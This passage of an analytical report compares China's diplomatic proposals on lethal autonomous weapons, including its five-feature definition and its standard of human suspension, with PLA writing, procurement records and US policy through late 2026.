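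China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW last November, endorses "people centered" military AI and further expert talks. It does not call for a treaty or mention human control of weapons. These omissions are weak evidence of a retreat from the 2018 statement, because the paper is mostly about the convention in general and landmines.

Xi returned to the subject with Donald Trump this autumn. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two largest powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to the Indian news site Moneycontrol (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries two versions of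 it:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

An air-defence battery that fires by itself at incoming missiles would break the first version but comply with the second, since shooting down a missile is not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "approve", because someone who switched the battery on that morning would count as involved.

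The September summit is a reason to be cautious about Bessent's account. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to CCTV News. The White House had apparently presented Chinese politeness as agreement, and Bessent may have done the same in November. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

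The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also deleted, though it would have suited China's 2022 proposal to prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol.

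| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2016 | A binding protocol | Proposes |
| Position paper, April 2018 | The meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon" | Describes |
| Statement in Geneva, 13 April 2018 | A ban on use only | Proposes |
| Position paper, December 2021 | Governance of military AI | Proposes |
| Working paper, August 2022 | A ban on one class of weapon and regulation of the rest | Proposes |
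| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment, not a treaty |
| Working paper, November 2025 | General principles and further talks | Describes |
| Xi and Trump, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Human involvement in military decisions, or in major operations only | Political commitment with no published terms |
| UN decision, 21 November 2026 | Work on an "instrument" by 2028 | Starts a process without limiting any weapon |

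None of these texts legally requires the PLA to keep a person in any decision loop. China is bound by the law of armed conflict, and it acknowledged in both its 2022 and 2025 papers that military AI must comply with that law.

### Five features in one weapon

The five features have hardly changed since 2018. In the 2022 version they are:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
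2. **Autonomy.** There is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

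In its 2018 paper, China used the list to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any one of the listed features fell outside the discussion. In its 2022 paper, China used it to define only the unacceptable ones. This was a real concession, because it put the other autonomous weapons in a class that governments should regulate.

The 2022 paper proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It does not state that a weapon with four of them is acceptable, and it introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to". Those words could mean that a weapon might be unacceptable for other reasons, or that diplomats might add a sixth condition, which would make the class smaller. Either way, the only ban China has offered covers weapons that have every feature on the list, and the offer is tentative because the paper suggests that the international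 community "could consider" working towards a ban.

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five of its listed features. It would leave out an ordinary pressure mine, which is lethal, acts without human intervention, cannot be switched off and explodes under soldiers and civilians alike, but does not learn. China would probably also call a mine "automatic" rather than "autonomous", a distinction its paper asks other governments to draw. A radar-hunting munition like the Israeli Harpy has three of the features if its crew cannot recall it, because it attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. The simulated group of loitering munitions that attacked without any communications also has three, since its software recognizes targets.

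The fourth feature, killing regardless of target, excludes the most weapons, because any weapon that tries to tell a tank from a bus, even badly, lacks it. A weapon with this feature would already be illegal under the law of armed conflict, and it would be useless to an army because it would kill the army's own soldiers.

Autonomy and evolution are defined vaguely enough to exclude more weapons. If "the entire process" includes the launch, someone always intervenes, so no weapon counts as autonomous. If it begins after the launch, many existing munitions do. On evolution, a designer who built a weapon to learn could reasonably claim to have expected whatever it learned. According to the paper, both features need "more specific evaluation criteria".

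Kania called the definition very narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a 2023 journal article that judged China to have set an "extremely high threshold". The Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not think the definition narrow. Their view has some support in a UN summary of the April 2018 talks, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It records that delegations discussed both self-learning and a "stop button" as possible defining traits, so those parts of the list were not unique to China.

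In 2022, seven European governments, including France and Germany, proposed their own two-part scheme, which according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* would outlaw weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This definition is also narrow, because a swarm launched by an officer arguably stays within a chain of command even if nobody can recall it. But it doesn't require the weapon to kill indiscriminately or to evolve, so it would cover a weapon that selected its targets carefully but operated outside human control and any chain of command.

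### The standard for acceptable weapons

Discussion of China's position usually covers only the five features, but the paragraph after the proposed ban in the 2022 paper is more demanding. Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy", but they are "always under human control", and people can suspend them "at any time". They must also comply with the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

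China proposed a ban on unacceptable weapons and a separate category of acceptable ones, but many real weapons fit neither. A weapon is unacceptable if nobody can ever stop it and it has four other features, and acceptable if somebody can always stop it. The Harpy, for example, cannot meet the standard for acceptable weapons without a recall link, but it has only three of the five features of an unacceptable one.

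The paper is also much weaker on enforcement. Each country would "decide on their own specific measures", so Beijing alone would judge whether a PLA weapon was always under human control.

Other passages leave room for the ideas in the military writing. The paper divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, the steps of the OODA loop, and argues that autonomy in some of them need not cause indiscriminate harm. It proposes that governments distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people, which would favour ships' guns and air-defence batteries. It also calls for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle, which could include an officer writing rules of engagement months before a battle.

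### The military ideas against each clause

The table compares the ideas in PLA writing with the 2022 paper's standard for acceptable weapons and its five-feature definition of the weapons it proposes to ban. It omits lethality, one of the five features, because all the weapons are lethal. "Consistent" means that the idea meets the standard for acceptable weapons. "Narrow definition only" means that it fails that standard but lacks at least one of the five features, so the proposed ban would not cover it. "Contrary" means that it has all five features or conflicts with a commitment that does not depend on the definition.

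| Military idea | Nobody intervenes during the whole task | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | People can suspend it at any time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision by an operator | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the operator has time | Consistent |
| Pre-set rules that headquarters can cancel | Possibly | No | No | No | Yes | Consistent |
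| Group approval of targets | No | No | No | No | Yes, while the link works | Consistent |
| Last-stretch guidance to a target the pilot marked | No | Only at the end | No | No | Not in the last seconds | Narrow definition only |
| Last-stretch software that finds its own target | No | Only after the link fails | No | No | No | Narrow definition only |
| A swarm that fights on without contact | Yes, if it never had contact | Yes, once contact is lost | No | No | No | Narrow definition only |
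| Out of the loop, with updates during the war | Yes | Possibly | No | Possibly | No | Narrow definition only |
| Machine command of strategic decisions | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Contrary |

Some of these results overstate how much control people have. The operator of a ship's gun facing a fast missile has two seconds to use the veto, which satisfies the words "can be suspended" but gives the operator little control. Group approval also passes, because China's papers require human control but don't say how carefully a person must check each target. An operator who approves ten vehicles after checking two therefore complies with them.

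The result for marked targets is probably too harsh. Read literally, "at any time" would rule out any missile that its crew cannot call back, and Chinese diplomats are very unlikely to have meant that. The length of time without human control is a more sensible measure. A drone that travels ten kilometres at 25 metres a second flies for 400 seconds, and if software tracks the marked target for the last 20 seconds, a person could have stopped the drone for 95 per cent of the flight. A swarm that loses its link at the start of an hour's search cannot be recalled for the whole hour. It also picks its targets during that time, whereas the pilot had already picked the drone's.

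The conflict is clearest for swarms. In October, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng proposed a swarm that would keep attacking after the enemy cut its links, so humans would not be able to suspend it whenever they chose. Yet the five features don't cover this swarm, because it would recognize its targets.

The last stage that Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng described on 12 November comes closest to the proposed ban. People may be out of the loop by then, and the system updates its own algorithms as it fights. If nobody could switch it off and it learned in ways its makers did not expect, it would have four of the five features. The fifth is killing regardless of target, and Sheng, Liang and Song clearly want the system to hit the enemy.

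The diplomatic and military literatures differ most in their attitude toward weapons that learn. Chinese diplomats list learning among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Chinese engineers put it near the top of their autonomy scales, and the state electronics firm CETC treats learning during operations as a capability that swarms still need to acquire. The two views are compatible only because the diplomats' definition is limited to learning "exceeding human expectations", and neither side has explained how to measure those expectations.

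The CCW papers are about weapons, so they don't cover command software. A system that plans a campaign and orders its start carries no payload, so none of the five features applies to it, and only the leaders' statements do. In 2019 Li Minghai thought that command by neural networks might extend to strategic decisions. If those decisions included starting a war, this would contradict both of Bessent's versions, and if they included using nuclear weapons, it would contradict the Lima statement. Li's forecast came before these statements and broke no commitment, but the PLA would break one if it acted on the forecast in either of these ways now.

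### Where officers and diplomats agree

In April 2019, more than five years before Xi and Biden met in Lima, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, who wanted AI to command missile defence, wrote that humans should control strategic decisions and weapons that cause mass casualties. The military writing thus anticipated the diplomatic commitment on nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the commitment, which covers major operations, is also consistent with their proposal, since they wanted people to decide when to start and stop fighting.

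PLA authors have also asked for limits similar to the diplomats' standard. Sheng, Liang and Song call for tests, traceable records and human review, which are more specific than the 2022 paper's call for weapons that are "secure, credible, reliable and manageable". Yang Lan wants rules on where decision aids may operate and how much authority they have, which would be one way to carry out the "tiered and categorized regulation" that the diplomats recommend.

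Some of the military writing discusses arms control. Sheng, Liang and Song demanded that humanity keep "final control" in a paragraph about arms races and the lack of international rules, nine days before the Geneva conference ended. The *PLA Daily* essay of May 2020 described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy for one is an agreement that each side can trust the others to keep. The essay therefore offers a military reason for the kind of protocol that China's diplomats had endorsed two years earlier. Both the essay and the 2022 working paper raise concerns about unintended escalation.

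State television uses American mistakes to make a similar case. The October programme that repeated the Lima wording also relayed a CNN report that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped to write it. The story supports keeping a person in the loop who has time to check. CCTV News did not ask whether Chinese systems could make the same mistake.

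### Why there may be no contradiction

A defender of China's position would argue that its diplomatic commitments are consistent with its military writing. Chinese diplomats proposed banning weapons that kill anyone they meet, cannot be stopped and teach themselves new abilities, and no PLA author has asked for such a weapon. The diplomats never promised that a person would approve each shot. The 2022 paper also describes the military purpose of autonomy in terms that *PLA Daily* might use, such as reducing dependence on people and improving survival on the battlefield. On this view, the appearance of "a high degree of autonomy" in both literatures shows agreement.

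The defender could add that control has levels. Under the artillery comparison that can justify area approval, the officer who launches a swarm has already made the most important decision. The phrase "missions assigned by human beings" in China's paper fits this view. "Always under human control" would then mean that a weapon never acts outside a mission that a person gave it.

Wang and Yan's signed article also carries less authority than the 2022 paper, which is a government document. If the two conflict, Wang and Yan have probably gone beyond official policy, as officers in many countries do when they write about future war. Nobody has shown that the PLA has fielded a swarm of the kind they describe. Many of the other texts only predict that people will leave the loop, and the government could sincerely want to prevent that.

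This argument rebuts the charge that China has broken its word. Apart from the stricter of Bessent's two versions, which China has not confirmed, no text in the first table forbids anything that PLA authors have proposed for weapons. The argument is weaker as a reading of the 2022 paper. "Suspended by human beings at any time" cannot mean control that ends when a mission is assigned, because people can suspend only something already under way.

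### Why there may be one

China told other governments what it considers an acceptable weapon, and its military newspaper has since printed Wang and Yan's proposal for a swarm that would not qualify, because people could not suspend it. A critic could point to this conflict without showing that the swarm belongs in China's unacceptable category. If the swarm fits neither category, China's scheme leaves out the most plausible future weapons.

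The critic can also point out that the Party directs both the foreign ministry and the PLA and that, as Lim argues, nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorization. An editor may print an article without agreeing with it, but a government that held firmly to the principle that humans must be able to suspend a weapon at any time would probably not let its officers argue in the PLA's own newspaper, three weeks before a review conference on that subject, for swarms that depend less on instructions from the rear.

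On 13 April 2018, the day China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Kania's article for the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses the two announcements together. The contest did not breach the proposed ban, which covered only use, and the swarms would have lacked several of the five features in China's definition of such weapons. Even so, a reader who knew only the headline about a ban would have been badly misled about its scope.

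Finally, the critic argues that a ban no army would want to break does not constrain the government that proposes it. By this argument, China's support for a protocol in Geneva shows little until its delegation says which weapons the protocol should cover.

Supervision, group approval and rules that headquarters can cancel are compatible with everything China has told other governments. Swarms and munitions that choose targets after losing contact fall outside the ban China has proposed, which is defined by five features, but they do not meet the standard for acceptable weapons in its 2022 proposal. This contradiction is limited to what happens when the link fails, and the articles that describe such weapons do not bind the PLA.

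The work that began with the decision of 21 November gives China a chance to remove it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states have until 2028 to produce a text. If the Chinese delegation proposes its own sentence about suspension at any time as a binding rule, that rule would require the PLA to give up the kind of weapons Wang and Yan want, or build them with a link that survives jamming. If the delegation proposes only the five features, the PLA could adopt every weapon in the comparison without breaking the new rule.

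## Explanations for the gap and what PLA purchasing shows

China's diplomats say an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time, while some officers want swarms that keep choosing targets after the enemy cuts their communications links. Four explanations could account for one government publishing both views. More than one may be true, but they imply different things about what the PLA will buy, test and put into service.

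### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that there is hardly any gap, because China's diplomats defined the weapon they would ban so narrowly that the PLA loses nothing. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, write that China wants a ban to separate weapons "completely devoid of any human control" from the many other kinds of autonomous weapon. On this account, the definition is part of military policy, and the PLA may build everything outside it. This explains the proposed ban well, but it does not explain why China's 2022 working paper also sets a standard for acceptable weapons. The diplomats had no need to write one if they only wanted to leave the PLA free.

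Alternatively, diplomats, officers and firms may write for different readers. A diplomat wants other governments to think China responsible, an officer wants an editor to accept an article, and a company wants an order. All of them could mean what they write and still contradict one another. But this cannot explain contradictions within one newspaper. In *PLA Daily*, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng forecast that people may leave the loop and also demanded that people keep final control, addressing the same readers both times.

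Chinese authors also emphasize human control when they write for readers at home. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps official, military and academic writing inside China and identifies three defining principles: "the primacy of Party-led human control", an ethics based on national sovereignty, and the strategic use of ambiguity. This finding suggests that "human control" may cover both a person's ability to stop a weapon and the Party's ability to command its army. A swarm that nobody can recall lacks the first kind of control, which is the kind the diplomats described, but a political commissar might still accept it if the Party ordered the launch.

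A more self-interested explanation is that China wants to restrain its rivals while freely developing its own systems. Bode and colleagues note that many Chinese analysts saw the United States as the leader in military AI and robotics after its quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 and its later drone campaigns in the Middle East. China's 2018 proposal called for a ban on use but not development, which would hold back the United States while allowing the PLA to catch up. China's 2021 position paper warned of states that might use their technological lead to "start a war or pursue hegemony". This year the defence ministry responded to reports of unrestricted American use of military AI by urging that such uses remain human-led, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*.

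This explanation conflicts with the one about the narrow definition. A ban too narrow to affect the PLA is also too narrow to affect the US armed forces, which have no more use than the PLA for a weapon that kills regardless of target. Such a proposal could embarrass Washington but not limit its arsenal. Bode and colleagues, who observed the Geneva talks, also saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding treaty. Chinese fears about autonomy are at least partly sincere. According to an analysis on Lawfare, Chinese experts worry about losing control of autonomous systems whose actions could escalate a conflict. Bresnick found similar misgivings in Chinese-language journals, where they would do little to restrain Washington.

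Finally, the military writing may describe aspirations far ahead of practice. In that case, the diplomats are describing weapons that exist or soon could, while the officers are imagining a war decades away. CETC's own list of what its swarms cannot yet do supports this explanation. But the diplomatic and military positions would still conflict once the technology caught up, perhaps soon, since software that steers a drone after its link fails is already in use in Ukraine.

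| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | China keeps all five features in Geneva, and the PLA buys weapons that lack at least one of them | A Chinese rule or treaty proposal that forbids a weapon the PLA wants |
| Different readers | Claims are cautious in Geneva, bold in military journals and boldest in brochures | The same mixture of claims in texts for a single audience |
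| Restraining rivals | China presses for limits where the United States leads and exempts its own programmes | China accepts inspections, or limits on a technology in which it leads |
| Aspiration ahead of practice | Purchases are small and experimental, and crews still approve attacks | Units train to let weapons choose targets after a link fails |

### Qiao-Franco and Bode on competing practices

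Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, study how practices create norms rather than looking for one hidden intention behind China's position. Practices are the things that people in an institution do repeatedly, and norms are shared ideas of what is appropriate. For example, if a navy's guns have fired automatically at missiles for decades, that arrangement comes to seem normal, even if no law or speech ever endorsed it.

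They examine Chinese practices in four areas: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. The study by Bode and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, has examples that fit each area:

- **Economy.** Industrial plans such as Made in China 2025 push firms towards automation, and much of the resulting technology also has military uses.
- **Science and technology.** The state finances AI research on a large scale but has also issued ethical guidelines, including principles for responsible AI in 2019, to keep civilian systems under human control.
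- **Defence.** Chinese firms have developed loitering munitions, including the CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets.
- **Diplomacy.** China has backed a ban modelled on the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons.

Qiao-Franco and Bode conclude that China's understanding of how people and machines should interact has "many shades of grey". They call China's position ambivalent because it repeatedly supports a legal ban but promotes a narrow understanding of the weapons it would cover, separating them from uses of AI it considers "beneficial". In their account, the four sets of practices compete, produce different ideas of human control and machine autonomy, and pull China's position in different directions.

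Their account explains more than the idea of different readers does, because it covers what institutions do as well as what they write. It also helps explain why observers disagree about whether China has been consistent. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes a clear Chinese position in Geneva that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. Qiao-Franco, interviewed for Mare's *Hoe China jojoot met AI* ("How China yo-yos with AI"), said that China's attitude changes constantly. The Lieber Institute is closer to the truth about the principle of human control, and Qiao-Franco about a treaty, which China has endorsed in some papers and statements and left out of others.

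The account is difficult to disprove because competing practices could produce almost any position. If one order from the Central Military Commission simultaneously changed what diplomats, officers, laboratories and firms did, that would be evidence against it. The study appeared in January 2023, before most of the purchasing records that could test it.

### What the PLA asked firms to build in 2023 and 2024

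A buyer has to describe what it wants, so purchasing records are a useful check on essays and speeches. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public notices inviting firms to bid for work) that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

They used a keyword list and a language model to find the AI-related notices in a larger collection. The model also translated the notices into English. They then read a large subset themselves, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and checked the Chinese originals.

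The 9,000 "AI-related" notices include requests for data collection and smart manufacturing, and none is for a major weapon system. Many of the sums are small and many deadlines are only three to six months away, which suggests that the military is seeking prototypes. Probasco and colleagues left out classified documents, set aside most notices about robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, and did not count requests by purpose. They also could not establish which projects succeeded. They quote the notices without citing each one because the notices are sensitive and have gone offline, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

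Many of the requests are for software that advises commanders. One was for a system to predict how certain types of events would develop, and another was for a system to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events at home and abroad. These requests fit Yang Lan's view of the machine as an assistant.

Other requests relate more directly to weapons. One described a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable links for fire support and reconnaissance. Another was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). A third was for software for autonomous systems that could take feedback on "human or agent scheduling", which seems to let either a person or a program assign tasks, at least in simulation.

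None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe mentions a person approving an attack. People appear mainly as users of information, as in requests for displays of network traffic that would help human operators notice anomalies. However, the study did not set out to look for approval rules, and their absence also reflects which steps of targeting the requests cover. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps and a few concern the last, while approval comes between choosing the weapon and engaging. A firm that writes software to recognize ships does not need to know who will give the order to fire, so its contract would look the same whether or not the PLA requires human approval.

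A few requests involve the moment of attack. The PLA wanted technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to improve torpedo homing. In both cases, as in terminal guidance, a person may choose the target and let software guide the weapon in the final seconds.

The communications requests may matter more for China's diplomatic position. The PLA sought algorithms to counter jamming and ways for mixed swarms of uncrewed vehicles to exchange data. A link that survives jamming would let an officer recall a swarm, as the 2022 paper requires, but it would also let the officer send the swarm more targets, so the PLA's motive is unclear from the purchase. Still, the PLA is paying for equipment that would let it keep the diplomats' promise, instead of relying only on drones that continue fighting without a link.

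The small budgets and short deadlines fit the view that theory is ahead of practice, but the PLA is evidently spending money to close the gap.

### Tenders, exercises and weapons since 2025

Later records concern autonomous weapons more directly. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found two dozen tenders and patents in which the military tried to fit drones with AI so that they could recognize and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Reuters contrasted these efforts with Chinese defence leaders' public commitment to human control of weapons. The documents do not prove that the military broke this commitment, since the drones could still require permission to attack. A patent shows only that someone had an idea, and Reuters could not verify the researchers' claims.

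One patent filing in the investigation came from Beihang University, which used the Chinese language model DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats. The phrase covers crewed light aircraft as well as drones.

DeepSeek appeared in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations in 2025, according to a Reuters count relayed by Taiwan News. PLA experts envision using it across the whole chain of command and reconnaissance, but the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that some powerful institutions back it while others remain sceptical. This disagreement fits competing practices better than a single coordinated plan to build in secret.

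The use of commercial models has continued this year. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, found that researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives published procurement records in November showing that the PLA wanted servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Other records covered practice networks for "intelligent attack" and software to help doctors make clinical decisions. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of American federal contracts, so they had a reason to choose the most alarming examples.

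The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes a follow-up by the CSET researchers that covers three years of procurement requests and adds uncrewed combat vehicles to the list of systems the PLA is testing. CETC, which makes the Atlas swarm, wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment", Liang reported. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), one Taiwan-based analyst thought China might already have overtaken the United States in AI for swarms. If so, the restraining-rivals explanation predicts that Beijing will now resist limits on swarms in particular. The Geneva talks will test this prediction by 2028.

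Lack of money is a less convincing reason for delay than it once was. A Washington consultancy calculated that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. However, that total includes ships and missiles and does not show how much China spends on autonomy.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, dated 23 December 2025, is the obvious source of evidence on PLA practice. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the report concentrates on new developments instead of repeating earlier background. The Pentagon judged that in 2024 the PLA tested essential parts of its options against Taiwan, including strikes on targets at sea and on land, strikes on US forces in the Pacific, and blocking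 access to ports (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’*, 2025). It also concluded that China is still speeding up its development of military AI (passage reproduced in Small Wars Journal).

These findings show that the force is active and that AI is a priority, but not whether a person approved each simulated strike or whether any weapon selected its own target. If an operational unit launched a swarm during an exercise, lost contact and let it continue, that would be strong evidence that such weapons are more than an aspiration. State television has broadcast engineers' claims that their swarms can continue after losing contact, which is evidence of a technical goal but not of how units train.

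### The American comparison

The United States also talks about human control while it builds autonomous weapons, but it has promised less. The Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bode and colleagues point out that it did not prohibit autonomous weapons. American diplomats said in 2018 that the phrase was flexible and that no fixed level of judgment suited every situation. They opposed a ban and argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

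China's gap between words and programmes is partly the result of a stricter promise than the American one. If an officer launched a swarm at an enemy airfield and nobody could recall it, the officer might still have exercised appropriate judgement before the launch, as the American wording requires. The swarm would not meet the Chinese wording of 2022, because nobody could suspend it. The same weapon would therefore create a gap in China but perhaps not in the United States. However, Beijing has reserved the right to judge for itself whether it has kept its promise.

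American statements can also conflict with American weapons. The stricter of the US treasury secretary's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding would be hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can engage incoming missiles automatically and that American diplomats have cited as a model of appropriate human involvement. Washington is not cutting back on drones either. The US Army alone requested $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*.

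China is more unusual in how little outsiders can check. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* describes American programmes that combine repeated legal reviews with testing, and asks whether Chinese designers build legal limits into a weapon or add them afterwards as rhetoric. The Pentagon keeps many details of its weapons secret, but its directive is public, so a critic can ask whether a weapon went through the required review. In 2023 Bode and colleagues knew of no public Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and had little information on whether the PLA was preparing one. A critic who suspects that a PLA swarm breaks the rules can therefore cite the diplomats' standard, but no published order that binds the unit flying it.
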